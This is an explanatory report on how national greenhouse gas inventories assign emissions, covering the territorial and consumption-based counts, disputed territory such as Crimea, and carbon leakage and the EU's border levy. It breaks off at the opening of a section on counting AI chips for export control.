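In May 1997, Brazil proposed the most radical alternative for setting targets. Industrialised countries as a group would cut their emissions of the three main greenhouse gases by 30% by 2020, and each country's share of the cut would depend on how much it had contributed to the rise in global temperature.

This can produce a very different division from one based on current emissions. Suppose two countries each emit 100 Mt a year, but one has done so for 100 years and the other for 20. Their current inventories are identical, but the first has emitted 10,000 Mt in total and the second 2,000 Mt. The first country's share of the effort would therefore be five times the second's, ignoring the gas that oceans and forests have since absorbed.

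Brazil's proposal was based on how long a country had been emitting rather than on its yearly emissions, but it still assigned each tonne to the country that released it. The method needed figures from long before 1988, which would have been a problem because emissions data from before 1990 were incomplete. Negotiators rejected a base period starting in 1988 partly for that reason.

Brazil had proposed dividing targets by contribution to warming. The Conference in Kyoto referred the scientific questions about historical responsibility to SBSTA, its scientific advisory body, and governments set the targets by pledging. No later climate treaty has used Brazil's method either. Brazil had also suggested a fund, financed by penalties on Annex I Parties that missed their targets, to pay for climate projects in developing countries. In informal talks this became the clean development mechanism,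 which replaced the penalties with voluntary investment in return for credits.

### Canada's claim for cleaner exports

After Kyoto, Canada challenged counting by territory. Its government argued that Canadian exports of natural gas and hydroelectricity to the United States reduced emissions there by replacing dirtier fuels. It wanted these reductions credited towards Canada's own target.

The complaint had some basis in the territorial count. Suppose Canada emits 1 Mt producing gas for export, and an American power company cuts its emissions from 10 Mt to 5 Mt by burning that gas instead of coal. Canada's inventory rises by 1 Mt and the US inventory falls by 5 Mt, so the country that supplied the cleaner fuel appears to do worse.

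Canada's claim departed from territorial counting more clearly than Brazil's, because it would have credited one country for emissions avoided in another. It also differed from a consumption-based count, which would have assigned the 1 Mt of emissions from gas production to the United States, because Canada wanted credit for coal that nobody had burned. The size of the credit would have depended on an estimate of what American power companies would otherwise have done, much as Denmark's correction depended on what its power stations would have burned in a normal year.

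The same 5 Mt would also have counted twice, once in the American inventory and once as a Canadian credit. Joint implementation avoids double counting by subtracting the credit from the host country's assigned amount, but the United States never ratified the Protocol, so it had no binding limit to reduce. If gas exporters deserve credit for replacing coal, coal exporters should arguably lose some of their allowance, and few would have accepted that. The other Parties did not agree to the credit, and Canada ratified the Protocol in December 2002 without it.

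## 2006 to 2026: errors in national statistics and disputed territory

No treaty since Kyoto has replaced the territorial count. The IPCC issued new guidelines in 2006 and refined them in 2019, and the Paris Agreement's reporting rules extended common methods to developing countries. Two decades of inventories make it possible to test the reasons for counting by territory. China's coal figures and Luxembourg's petrol sales show how reliable fuel statistics are, and Crimea shows what happens when two states claim the same territory.

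### The boundary since 2006

In the 2019 refinement, Goodwin and colleagues define the boundary as "national territory and offshore areas over which the country has jurisdiction". The 1995 definition also covered "administered" territories, a term absent from the 2019 definition. Both definitions place almost every power station and farm in the same country's inventory, but they could differ on land that a state runs without accepted title.

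The exception for road fuel remains, but the IPCC's explanation for it has changed. In 1995 the IPCC expected the error to be small, and in 1996 it cited "political responsibility". Goodwin and colleagues give a third reason, which is that fuel sales statistics are widely available and usually much more accurate.

Emissions from fuel for international ships and aircraft also remain outside national totals. According to UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (2026), Annex I emissions from this fuel rose between 1990 and 2024, while the national totals, without land use and forestry, fell by 31%. The excluded emissions have therefore grown relative to the totals.

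Countries can now choose among several approaches to the carbon in wood products, instead of assuming that it escapes where the tree grew. But if an exporter keeps exported wood in its own account and the importer counts the carbon when the wood burns, both report the same tonne. In 2006 the IPCC also stopped accepting potential emissions as a basic method for fluorinated gases, so countries now have to estimate actual emissions.

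A 2018 decision, 18/CMA.1, sets out the Paris Agreement's detailed reporting rules and requires every Party to use the 2006 guidelines. Each inventory has a written document and a set of common tables. According to UNFCCC, Annex I Parties that have joined the agreement follow the same rules for their yearly inventories under the Convention. Developing countries had previously reported less often and under looser guidelines. Industry Decarbonization's private archive, *UNFCCC Emission Data Downloads*, holds tables from 110 countries for 2024, the first reporting round under the Paris Agreement, but from only 44 for 2025, when most developing countries had no report due.

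These rules extended the territorial count to many more governments without changing how it works. A developing country filing its first full inventory assigns a power station's emissions the same way Norway does.

### Revisions to the 1990 figures

Governments are still correcting their estimates of 1990 emissions. In 2026, 41 Annex I Parties recalculated them because of changes in activity data, emission factors or methods. When land use and forestry were excluded, the estimates changed by less than 1% for 35 of these Parties and by more than 2% only for the United Kingdom. Eight Parties had changes above 2% when land use and forestry were included.

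| Party | Without land use | With land use |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | +0.03% | −12.95% |
| Iceland | −1.08% | −12.62% |
| Poland | −0.04% | −4.53% |
| United Kingdom | −2.28% | −2.29% |

*Change in estimated 1990 emissions after the recalculations of 2026, from UNFCCC.*

Finland's figure without land use hardly changed, so almost all of its revision came from forests and soils. The contrast is partly arithmetic, because forests that absorb a lot of CO2 shrink the net total and make any correction a larger share of it. Even so, the estimates for fuel and industry are much more stable than they were when Sweden revised its transport figures in the 1990s. A stable estimate can still be wrong if compilers keep using the same inaccurate emission factor.

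Revisions to forest figures can be large. Interfax (2024) reported that a Russian project using a "sovereign methodology" had refined 22 of the coefficients used to calculate the country's emissions. The project estimated that Russian forests absorb about 1,157 Mt CO2e a year, roughly 440 Mt more than previously calculated. *Anthropogenic Greenhouse Gas Fluxes in Russia* describes new national data and coefficients for forests, farmland and waste, which lowered Russia's estimated net emissions for 2021 from 1.7 to 1.1 billion tonnes (Gt) CO2e. The 0.6 Gt difference is larger than the United Kingdom's 2024 emissions excluding land use.

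The new Russian values may be more accurate, since the IPCC encourages countries to replace its standard values with local ones. But they also make it easier for Russia to meet a target for net emissions, and outsiders cannot check them against trade records, as they can with figures for coal or oil.

### Burned fuel and leaking methane

Most of the emissions that Annex I Parties report come from the sources they measure best. CO2 made up 81% of their emissions in 2024, excluding land use, and the energy sector produced 6.89 of the 8.85 Gt CO2e, mostly from burning fuel. In developing countries, farming and forests often have a larger share, so the Paris rules extended common methods to many inventories that are harder to compile.

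Even in the energy sector, methane leaks are hard to estimate. Annex I Parties put leaks and other losses from producing and transporting fuel at 0.41 Gt CO2e. Leakage depends heavily on faulty equipment, which production statistics do not record. In *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (2018), Alvarez and colleagues scaled up measurements from individual facilities and compared the results with aircraft observations over areas that produced about 30% of American gas. They estimated that the supply chain emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, about 60% more than the US government's inventory showed. They thought this was probably because inventory methods miss gas released when equipment malfunctions.

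Researchers can also estimate emissions from the concentration of a gas in the air, measured from towers, aircraft or satellites. They use a model of the winds to work out where the gas came from and adjust the assumed emissions until the modelled concentrations match the measured ones. This is easier for a fluorinated gas, which has few natural sources, than for CO2, which plants and soils absorb and release in large quantities.

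These checks give the territorial count an advantage that the IPCC did not mention in 1995. Air samples can show that methane came from a gas field in Texas, but not who owns the field or who will use the gas. Researchers can therefore compare the samples directly with a territorial figure, but they must first use economic data to correct a residence-based or consumption-based one. The direct comparison fails where inventories depart from territory, as they do for road fuel.

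### China's coal statistics

Even for fuel, an inventory's accuracy depends on the underlying energy statistics. In *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (2012), Guan and colleagues calculated China's CO2 emissions from two sets of official energy data, one national and one provincial. For 2010, the provincial total was 1.4 Gt higher than the national figure, a gap larger than Japan's total reported emissions that year (1.29 Gt CO2e). The main discrepancies were in the energy recorded for coal washing and manufacturing.

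China later published higher national coal figures. In November 2015 *The New York Times* reported that the country had been burning up to 17% more coal a year than the government had disclosed.

The standard emission factors were also wrong for China, but they overstated its emissions. Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production in China*, measured the carbon in Chinese coal and found emission factors on average 40% below the IPCC's default values. They also concluded that China had used 10% more energy in 2000–2012 than its national statistics showed. Overall, their estimate of emissions from fuel and cement in 2013 was 14% lower than those in other prominent inventories.

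In 1995 the IPCC had recommended estimating emissions from fuel supply because it was "simple to record", but China's experience shows that it can be hard to record accurately in a large, fast-growing economy. These errors are not a reason to count emissions another way, because residence-based and consumption-based counts would need the same coal figures and more further estimates than counting by territory does.

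### Luxembourg's fuel sales

The quantity of fuel sold in Luxembourg is well known, but drivers burn much of it abroad. Fuel has long been cheaper in Luxembourg than in neighbouring countries, so commuters and lorry drivers fill up before crossing the border, and their emissions count as Luxembourg's. Transport produces 53% of the country's greenhouse gas emissions, and IEA's *Luxembourg 2026* (2026) attributes this share to energy use by non-residents. If the share applies to the 2024 total of 7.5 Mt CO2e, transport accounts for about 4 Mt.

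Luxembourg emits 13 tonnes of CO2e per person, compared with a European Union average of eight, largely because it sells cheap fuel to non-residents, according to Delano, a Luxembourg news outlet. Anyone who takes the 13 tonnes as a measure of residents' own emissions will overestimate them.

In 1995 the IPCC expected the error to be small, which is reasonable for large countries. If drivers bought 100,000 tonnes of diesel in Belgium instead of Luxembourg, at about 3.2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of diesel, 0.32 Mt of CO2 would move from Luxembourg's inventory to Belgium's. Luxembourg's total would fall by 4% and Belgium's would rise by 0.3%, although the vehicles' emissions had not changed.

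Such a shift also makes it hard to judge climate policy. Provisional figures in Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg's Greenhouse Gas Emissions Drop by 3.5% in 2025* put transport emissions 48% below their 2005 level. Some of this drop could come from less driving or cleaner vehicles, and some from drivers who now fill up in another country. The government can push fuel sales to these drivers up or down because it sets the fuel tax. An environmental group warned in 2026 that recent government decisions could encourage "fuel tourism", according to Chronicle.lu's *Mouvement Ecologique Raises Concerns over Luxembourg's Climate Progress*.

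Luxembourg's inventory therefore records fuel sales accurately but not emissions within its borders. Measurability has justified counting by territory best for CO2 from fuel in countries with good statistics, less well for methane leaks, and least well for forests and soils, which inventories count by territory even though governments cannot measure them precisely.

### The missing American inventory

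The system also depends on governments submitting their figures. The United States missed the April 2025 deadline. CBS News reported that the non-profit Environmental Defense Fund obtained the finished inventory for 1990 to 2023 through a freedom of information request and published it. But the American row in UNFCCC's *National Inventory Submissions 2025* (2025) is blank, as is the one for 2026.

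The secretariat's total of 8.85 Gt CO2e for "all Annex I Parties" in 2024 also includes nothing for the United States, as adding up the individual countries confirms. Because states are sovereign, each reports on itself under the Convention. This rule keeps outsiders from imposing a figure on a government, but here it leaves one of the world's largest emitters out of the total.

### Crimea in two inventories

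Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. On 27 March that year, the UN General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's internationally recognised borders in resolution 68/262. According to the campaign group Crude Accountability, the dispute over inventories began in 2016, when Russia first included Crimea's emissions in its reports.

Ukraine continued to count emissions from Crimea and the occupied parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. It lacked official statistics for these areas, so for 2014–2021 the Ministry of Environmental Protection and Natural Resources of Ukraine (2023) added expert estimates to official data for the rest of the country.

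The full-scale invasion of 2022 made this harder. *Ukraine's Greenhouse Gas Inventory 1990-2023* (2025) reports that slightly over 7% of Ukraine's territory was outside government control from 2014 until early 2022. The share then rose to around 20%, before Ukraine regained about 8% of its territory. The war destroyed statistical offices and archives. A law of March 2022 also lets organisations postpone reporting data, including data the inventory needs, until three months after martial law ends. The compilers used methods from the 2006 guidelines to fill the gaps, extrapolating and substituting other data so that the inventory would still cover the whole country.

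Russia has better access to data from Crimea, but it lacks some data for other land it claims. On 8 November 2024 it submitted an inventory for 85 of the 89 regions it counts as its own, according to The Star's *Russia's claim of emissions in annexed Ukraine regions draws protests at COP29* (2024). The four missing regions were Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, which Russia had declared annexed in September 2022. Russia attributed the omission to a lack of baseline data on land use there, and did not withdraw its claim to the regions.

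Russia and Ukraine follow the same rules. The *Национальный доклад о кадастре антропогенных выбросов парниковых газов* (2024), from Russia's weather service, Roshydromet, cites decision 18/CMA.1, and so does Ukraine's inventory. Common methods can settle how to estimate emissions from a Crimean power station, but not which government should report them.

### How the secretariat handled the dispute

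At climate talks in Bonn in 2018, Ukraine asked the secretariat to review Russia's reporting, exclude any inventory with data from Crimea, and keep documents off its website if readers might take them as recognising a change in Ukraine's borders. The United States, Australia and Canada supported Ukraine, according to Climate Home News. E&E News' *Russia used U.N. climate process to bolster claim to Crimea* quotes an American negotiator as saying the United States would continue to oppose Russian attempts to "normalize its illegitimate policy".

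Russia also sent the secretariat complaints about Ukraine's inventories. One concerned a July 2016 report in which Ukraine accused Russia of armed aggression. Russia called this "absolutely incorrect" and denied being a party to what it described as an internal Ukrainian conflict. In a later statement, Russia objected to an inventory for 1990–2020 that described Crimea as temporarily occupied, and referred to the peninsula's declaration of independence.

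The secretariat publishes inventories "as received". A note on its website says that publication implies no opinion about the legal status of any territory or its borders. A footnote next to Russia's name says that Russia provided the information and that the General Assembly addressed the status of Crimea and Sevastopol in resolution 68/262. VOA reported in November 2024 that Ukraine was again asking the secretariat to resolve the dispute, but the 2025 and 2026 pages have the same footnote.

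The footnote also appears in the secretariat's August 2026 report, which includes Russia's total as submitted in the combined figures. If both countries' latest inventories still cover Crimea, the combined total counts its emissions twice. The duplication would be small, because Crimea accounts for only part of Ukraine's total, which was 227 Mt CO2e in 2024, less than 3% of the reported Annex I total.

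Other governments have similar disputes. The United Kingdom and Argentina have both claimed the emissions of sheep farms on the Falkland Islands, according to E&E News. In 2025, at Türkiye's request, the secretariat published a statement from the Turkish government about the inventory of what Türkiye calls "the Greek Cypriot side".

### Two claims to the same land

In a hypothetical case, state A occupies an area that most governments recognise as part of state B. The area emits 10 Mt a year, the rest of A emits 80 Mt, and the rest of B emits 40 Mt, for a total of 130 Mt.

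| Who includes the disputed area | State A | State B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B, by recognised borders | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Only A, by actual control | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Both | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Neither | 80 | 40 | 120 |

*Emissions in Mt CO2e.*

Territorial inventories add up to the correct total only if governments agree on their borders. Either of the first two rules would avoid double counting, but each requires someone to decide between the states' claims, and the secretariat has no mandate to settle borders. Publishing both inventories with a footnote makes the total slightly too high but lets the climate process continue.

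Including a disputed area can also change how much progress a country appears to have made. Suppose emissions in the rest of country A fell from 100 Mt in 1990 to 80 Mt, and those in the disputed area fell from 20 to 10 Mt. A's emissions fell by 20% without the area, but by 25% (from 120 to 90 Mt) if it is included in both years. A state can therefore improve its record by annexing land where the economy has collapsed. Ukraine's emissions fell by 76.5% between 1990 and 2024 and Russia's by 32.4%, so including Crimea could improve Russia's record, although Crimea's own trend may differ from Ukraine's.

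Counting emissions by residence or consumption would not avoid the problem. For a residence-based count, statisticians would have to decide whether a company in Crimea belongs to the Russian or the Ukrainian economy. For a consumption-based count, they would also have to assign the people who live there to one of the two economies.

The sovereignty reason works where one state has both the legal right and the power to govern a place. This is true of nearly all the land where people burn fuel, so disputes over inventories are rare. In Crimea, however, international law supports Ukraine's claim to report the emissions, while Russia controls the power stations and their records. Ukraine's latest climate target still applies to all the land within its internationally recognised borders, according to Enerdata's *Ukraine aims to cut net GHG emissions by 65% in 2035* (2025). Unless Ukraine regains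 the occupied areas by 2035, its government will be answerable for emissions it cannot regulate or measure directly.

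## 1994 to 2026: the case for counting emissions by consumption

Ukraine reports emissions in Crimea that it cannot regulate. Critics of the territorial count point to the opposite problem, that governments need not report some emissions they can influence. A country can meet its target while factories abroad emit more and more to supply it. The critics want governments to count emissions by consumption, instead of or alongside the territorial count.

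In the month the Convention entered into force, Wyckoff and Roop (1994) warned in *The embodiment of carbon in imports of manufactured products* that many climate policies aimed only to reduce domestic emissions and ignored the carbon released in making imports. They expected this to matter more if only some countries had to cut their emissions. They estimated that making the manufactured goods imported by Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States caused emissions equivalent to about 13% of the six countries' total. The figure leaves out exports, so it does not show whether the six were net importers of emissions. Three years later, the Kyoto Protocol set limits only for Annex I Parties, the situation Wyckoff and Roop had worried about.

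### Measuring the emissions in trade

To estimate the emissions from producing imports, economists use input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other industry. Suppose a machine worth €1,000 contains €200 of steel, and the exporting country's steel industry emits 3 kg of CO2 per euro of sales. The steel adds 600 kg to the machine's emissions. The economist repeats this for the electricity the steelmaker bought, and so on back along the supply chain. If some of the steel came from a third country, the economist also needs that country's table.

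In *Environmental Spill Overs* (2002), Ahmad of the OECD applied the method to seven member countries, including the United States and Japan. In 1995 their manufactured imports accounted for about 1.5 Gt of CO2, a quarter of what the seven emitted at home. Subtracting the emissions from their exports left net imports of about 0.5 Gt, more than all but seven countries emitted directly.

Later studies covered most of the world economy. *CO2 Embodied in International Trade with Implications for Global Climate Policy* (Peters and Hertwich, 2008) examined 87 countries and regions and found that producing traded goods and services emitted 5.3 Gt of CO2 in 2001, more than a fifth of the global total. *Consumption-based accounting of CO2 emissions* (Davis and Caldeira, 2010) put the figure at 6.2 Gt, or 23%, for 2004. Davis and Caldeira also calculated that China's net exports of emissions were 22.5%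 of the emissions it produced, and that several rich European countries imported more than 30% of the emissions from producing what they consumed.

Each study covers a single year, so neither can show whether trade undermined targets that countries measure against 1990. *Growth in emission transfers via international trade from 1990 to 2008* (Peters et al., 2011) provides yearly data for 113 countries and 57 economic sectors. Emissions from producing traded goods and services rose from 4.3 Gt in 1990 to 7.8 Gt in 2008. The net transfer from developing to developed countries is the emissions from producing what developing countries export to developed countries, minus the emissions from producing what they import from them. It rose from 0.4 to 1.6 Gt over the same period, which was more than the reductions under the Kyoto Protocol. Encyclopedia's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions Accounting* (2022)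 reproduces the totals.

| | 1990 | 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed countries, territorial | 14.2 | 13.9 | −2% |
| Developed countries, consumption | 14.5 | 15.5 | +7% |
| Developing countries, territorial | 7.7 | 16.4 | +113% |
| Developing countries, consumption | 7.4 | 14.8 | +100% |

*Emissions in Gt CO2. "Developed" means countries with a Kyoto target.*

The critics' case is strongest in the first two rows. By territory, developed countries appeared to have stabilised their emissions, while the emissions caused by their consumption were still growing. Lawrence Berkeley National Lab's *Embodied carbon in the U.S. manufacturing and trade* likewise reports that some countries cut emissions by more than their Kyoto targets required, but the emissions in their imports changed by at least as much as their domestic emissions.

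However, the same data show that rich countries' imports explain only a small part of the growth in emissions elsewhere. Developing countries' emissions rose by 8.7 Gt, and about a sixth of that increase came from making goods for developed countries (up from 1.1 to 2.6 Gt). Most of the rest came from producing goods and services that people in developing countries used.

### The newest figures

The net transfer has stopped growing relative to world emissions and may have shrunk. In 2008 it equalled about 5% of the global total. *The 2023 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2023) puts it at 4.2% for 2021, and *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024) at 3.7% for 2022. These reports group countries by the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, so the comparison with 2008 is only approximate.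 The gross flow is much larger, as producing goods and services for trade between the groups caused 18.7% of global CO2 emissions in 2022.

The choice of count still makes a large difference for some countries. T20 Brasil compared the two counts for G20 members' 2021 emissions and found that the total for the G20's advanced economies was 1.55 Gt of CO2 higher by consumption than by territory.

| Country or group | Consumption-based total compared with territorial |
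|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 48% higher |
| France | 36% higher |
| European Union | 25% higher |
| Japan | 15% higher |
| United States | 11% higher |
| China | 9% lower |
| Russia | 21% lower |
| South Africa | 30% lower |

*CO2 only, 2021.*

China exports more emissions than any other country in the comparison, yet its consumption-based total is more than 90% of its territorial total. Counting by consumption would shift some responsibility to Europe, but China would remain the world's largest emitter.

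### Carbon leakage and ordinary trade

An increase in imported emissions can have two different causes. A carbon tax may push a steel mill abroad, or a country may buy foreign goods because labour there is cheaper. Researchers call an emissions increase that unequal climate policies cause "strong" carbon leakage. "Weak" leakage also includes shifts due to technology, resources and other ordinary reasons for trade, according to *Does China’s Pilot Carbon Market Cause Carbon Leakage?*

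The difference matters because a consumption-based count cannot show it. In a hypothetical country, a mill emits 1.5 Mt of CO2 a year making 1 million tonnes of steel, while foreign mills emit 2 Mt to make the same amount.

| What happens | Territorial | Consumption | World | Strong leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax closes the mill, and imports replace it | −1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
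| Cheap foreign labour closes the mill, and imports replace it | −1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| The mill stays open, and demand for imports grows | 0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0 |

*Changes in Mt CO2. The first two columns are for the importing country.*

In the first case, the tax made the climate problem worse. In the second, climate policy had no effect, but the government can still report the 1.5 Mt drop as progress towards its target. The third case adds the most to the country's consumption-based total and involves no relocation.

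Ordinary trade probably explains most of the transfers before 2008. Peters and colleagues found that manufacturing that uses relatively little energy played a key role, whereas a carbon price would mainly drive out energy-intensive industries such as steel and cement. The transfers were also growing long before 2005, when the Protocol entered into force and the EU started its carbon market. T20 Brasil attributes the pattern partly to cheap labour and natural resources in emerging economies, but also to uneven climate policy.

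Estimates of strong leakage vary with the method. *The role of border carbon adjustment in unilateral climate policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compared 12 economic models of a group of rich countries cutting emissions alone. In the models, for every 100 Mt that these countries cut, emissions elsewhere rose by 5 to 19 Mt, with an average of 12 Mt. Part of this leakage comes through fuel prices rather than imported goods. When some countries burn less oil and coal, world prices fall and other countries burn more. A consumption-based count would assign that increase to consumers in those other countries, so it would not correct this kind of leakage.

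Studies of past data disagree about carbon leakage. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, examined 40 countries from 1995 to 2007 and estimated that Kyoto commitments reduced domestic emissions by about 7% but did not reduce the emissions from consumption, because imports made up the difference. China joined the World Trade Organization in the middle of this period, just as many governments were ratifying the Protocol. The researchers used statistical methods to separate the effect of China's entry from that of Kyoto, but it is hard to be sure that they fully succeeded. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, looked at trade flows under the EU's carbon market and found no evidence of leakage. Carbon prices were low and industry received many free permits, so this is weaker evidence about what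 would happen if firms had to pay a high price in full.

Leakage also does less harm when foreign factories are nearly as clean as domestic ones. Meng, Huo and colleagues (2023) found in *The narrowing gap in developed and developing country emission intensities* that the gap between them has been closing. If the foreign mills in the example emitted 1.6 Mt instead of 2 Mt, replacing the domestic mill would raise world emissions by only 0.1 Mt.

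The critics can make their main argument without proving strong leakage. They can say that a country that buys steel bears some responsibility for the emissions from making it, whatever its reason for importing, and that its demand gives it influence over the producer. Defenders of the territorial count have three replies.

### The importer has no authority over a foreign factory

A government has legal authority over emissions at home but only indirect influence over those abroad, as Encyclopedia notes. This argument from control for the territorial count is correct about regulation, but it leaves out an importing government's power over what enters its own market.

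The EU is now using that power through its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), a charge on the emissions from making certain imports. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have had to report these emissions since October 2023, and the charge applies to goods imported since 1 January 2026. Importers will start buying certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027, at a price linked to the EU's carbon market. They can deduct any carbon price the producer already paid abroad. Importers that bring in less than 50 tonnes of the covered goods a year are exempt, but this exemption does not apply to hydrogen or electricity.

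The charge will be small at first for relatively clean producers. EU factories still receive most of their emission permits free, up to a benchmark for their product, and importers get a matching deduction. Both will end by 2034. In a simplified example with invented prices and benchmarks, a foreign mill emits 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, the EU benchmark is 1.5 tonnes, and a permit costs €80.

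| | 2026 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge if the mill emits 2 tonnes | €43 | €160 |
| Charge if it cuts emissions to 1.5 tonnes | €3 | €120 |
| Saving from the cut | €40 | €40 |

*Per tonne of steel.*

The mill therefore has as much reason to cut its emissions in 2026 as in 2034, provided the importer reports the mill's actual emissions. If the importer uses the EU's default values instead, cutting emissions saves no money.

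The levy weakens the first reply, because it gives a foreign producer a financial reason to cut emissions without the EU regulating the plant. But its influence is limited. Producing the goods that the EU bought from China in 2019 emitted about 201 Mt, according to Climate Leadership Council's *Embodied Carbon in Trade* (2022). China emitted around 10 Gt of CO2 that year, so about 98% of its emissions were for other customers. A foreign steel company with several mills could also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which would make the EU's imports look cleaner without changing world emissions.

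The levy also misses much of the trade that worries the critics. It does not cover cars, computers and most other finished goods, although manufacturing of this kind was important in the growth of transfers up to 2008. *Embodied Carbon Tariffs* points out that much of the carbon in manufactured goods comes from the electricity that factories use, but in 2026 the EU charges for these emissions only for cement and fertilisers. Even a broader levy would probably leave much of the leakage, since border levies reduced average leakage only from 12% to 8% in the model comparison by Böhringer and his colleagues.

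Governments can also influence foreign producers through their own purchasing. California's Buy Clean law limits the emissions from producing certain building materials used in state construction projects, wherever the supplier is. The limits affect only what the state buys.

Neither policy required a change to any national inventory. The emissions from a Turkish steel mill remain in Türkiye's inventory even when a European importer pays for them. An importing government can therefore use its influence over emissions abroad under the territorial count. The critics can answer that it has little reason to do so, because cutting emissions abroad does not help it meet its target. That is a fair point, although the EU also introduced the levy to protect its own industry from competitors that pay no carbon price.

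### The estimates need other countries' data

A consumption-based inventory needs statistics from every country in the supply chain, not just the one reporting, as a territorial inventory does. In 2002, Ahmad had input-output tables for 19 countries, which supplied only about 60% of American and Japanese imports. For the rest, he used emission ratios from countries he thought were similar. Using the OECD average instead would have lowered the estimate of imported emissions by about 30% for both the United States and Japan. He considered this an extreme assumption, since OECD factories were among the cleanest, but the difference shows how sensitive the estimate was to the missing data.

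He also found that one country's record of its imports often differed from its trading partner's record of the same goods as exports. His tables divided each economy into 17 industries, so every steel mill in a country had the same emissions per dollar. If buyers switched from a dirty mill to a clean one in the same exporting country, the importing country's figure would not change. The calculation would therefore miss the kind of influence that the critics want buyers to use. The EU avoids this problem in its levy by asking for data on individual plants.

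The data have improved since then. T20 Brasil argues that they are no longer a barrier, at least for the G20. Our World in Data's *Share of global CO₂ consumption-based emissions* (2026) covers every year from 1990 to 2025, and the countries without sufficient trade data account for only 3% of the global total. The series leaves out land use and does not assign international flights and shipping to any country.

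The yearly consumption figures in the Global Carbon Budget, a widely used dataset, are less exact than they may look. *Beyond Production-Based Accounting* (2025) explains that researchers had detailed tables of the world economy for six years, the last of them 2014, and estimated the other years up to 2021 from GDP and trade statistics. The uncertainty in a country's total is about 5–10%, reportedly comparable to that of territorial inventories, but figures for trade between two particular countries can be less certain.

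Estimates still differ considerably between sources. The Climate Leadership Council, an American advocacy group, estimates that in 2019 the United States was a net importer of 800 Mt of emissions and the EU of 430 Mt. In T20 Brasil's figures for 2021, the EU is the larger net importer. Changes in trade over two years seem unlikely to explain this, so the cause is probably a difference in method.

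Consumption-based estimates also depend on the territorial data that their supporters want to supplement. The OECD's *CO2 emissions embodied in international trade and domestic final demand* starts from the IEA's figures for fuel burned in each country and then reassigns the emissions along supply chains. Any error in China's coal statistics therefore becomes an error in the British and American totals. If China revised its coal use upwards by 10%, the emissions in British imports from China would rise by up to about 10%, and the British government could not check or correct the revision.

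An uncertainty of 5–10% does little harm in a published statistic, but it is a problem if a country that must cut emissions by 8% faces a penalty for cutting them by only 6%. A consistent error may cancel out in a comparison of two years, but an error that changes as trade moves between suppliers will not. Peters concluded in 2008 that greater uncertainty and a wider boundary might make consumption-based inventories difficult to use directly in climate policy.

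### Exporters would lose responsibility for their technology

If a country exports all the steel from a mill that emits 10 Mt, the mill adds nothing to that country's consumption-based total. Replacing the mill's coal furnaces with cleaner ones might cut its emissions to 5 Mt. The buyers' totals would then fall by a combined 5 Mt, but the exporter's total would not change, so the government with the power to require the new furnaces would get no credit for the cut.

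This objection matters most for countries that export a large share of their emissions. Net exported emissions equal 30% of South Africa's territorial emissions but only 9% of China's. Gross exports are larger than net exports, so the two governments would lose responsibility for more than these shares. They would still have some incentive to cut emissions, because the same power stations supply export factories and households, and closing a coal plant reduces emissions from both.

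The territorial count creates the opposite difficulty for exporters. Encyclopedia cites an estimate that 69% of Norway's CO2 emissions came from producing exports. A country in that position could meet its target by exporting less, even if a dirtier producer took over its customers and the world gained nothing.

Peters discusses a compromise that weights the two inventories consistently, so that producer and consumer share responsibility. With equal weights, the exporter and the buyers in the steel example would each report 5 Mt at first and 2.5 Mt after the mill installed new furnaces. Both sides would gain from the improvement, but each would have only half as much reason to pay for it. Governments would also have to agree on the weights, since no calculation can determine what the buyer's share should be. A shared count would still need all the foreign data that a consumption-based one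 needs.

### Why the official count did not move

Several governments publish figures for consumption emissions but do not use them for their international targets. The United Kingdom publishes them every year, and France, Sweden and Denmark also produce official estimates. In 2022 a Swedish parliamentary committee proposed a national target for consumption emissions, which would have supplemented the territorial target.

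One reason for this arrangement is that countries cannot easily switch one at a time. If the steel-buying country counted by consumption while the exporter still counted by territory, both would report the mill's 10 Mt. If only a net exporter switched, some emissions could go uncounted. A published supplement avoids both problems because nobody adds it to the official inventories. Switching every country at once would mean reopening targets that countries had agreed to on the basis of territorial counts.

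Importing countries also have little to gain from counting emissions by consumption. The United Kingdom would have to explain a CO2 total 48% higher than it reports now. Exporters such as Russia would report less, but they might not welcome the change either, because importing governments would have a stronger reason to ask for data from exporters' factories and to tax their goods. T20 Brasil notes that border levies already cause disputes between the G20's net importers and exporters of emissions.

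Long use has also made the territorial count harder to replace. *Beyond Production-Based Accounting* describes this as path dependency, in which an established way of measuring makes some ideas of fairness easier to put into practice than others. T20 Brasil similarly argues that research concentrated on territorial data because governments were already collecting them.

The Paris Agreement removed part of the obstacle, because a government can add a consumption target to its own climate plan without asking others to change theirs. T20 Brasil recommended that G20 countries first agree on a common method and publish the results regularly, then include non-binding consumption targets in the plans due from 2025.

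## 2023 to 2026: how AI chips are counted

Since November 2026, US export rules for AI chips have taken into account who uses the chips, much as a consumption-based inventory assigns emissions to the consumer. A data centre abroad may need a licence depending on which companies rent its computing power. Earlier rules depended mainly on which country received the chips and where the buyer was headquartered. Governments have not agreed on a national inventory of AI chips, so these rules and the proposals for an AI treaty are the best guide to what such an inventory might count.

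### Why governments might count chips

Export control is the main reason so far for counting AI chips by country. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries because it fears they could use powerful AI for weapons, cyberattacks or surveillance. If it also limits how much computing power other countries can buy, it needs a running total for each.

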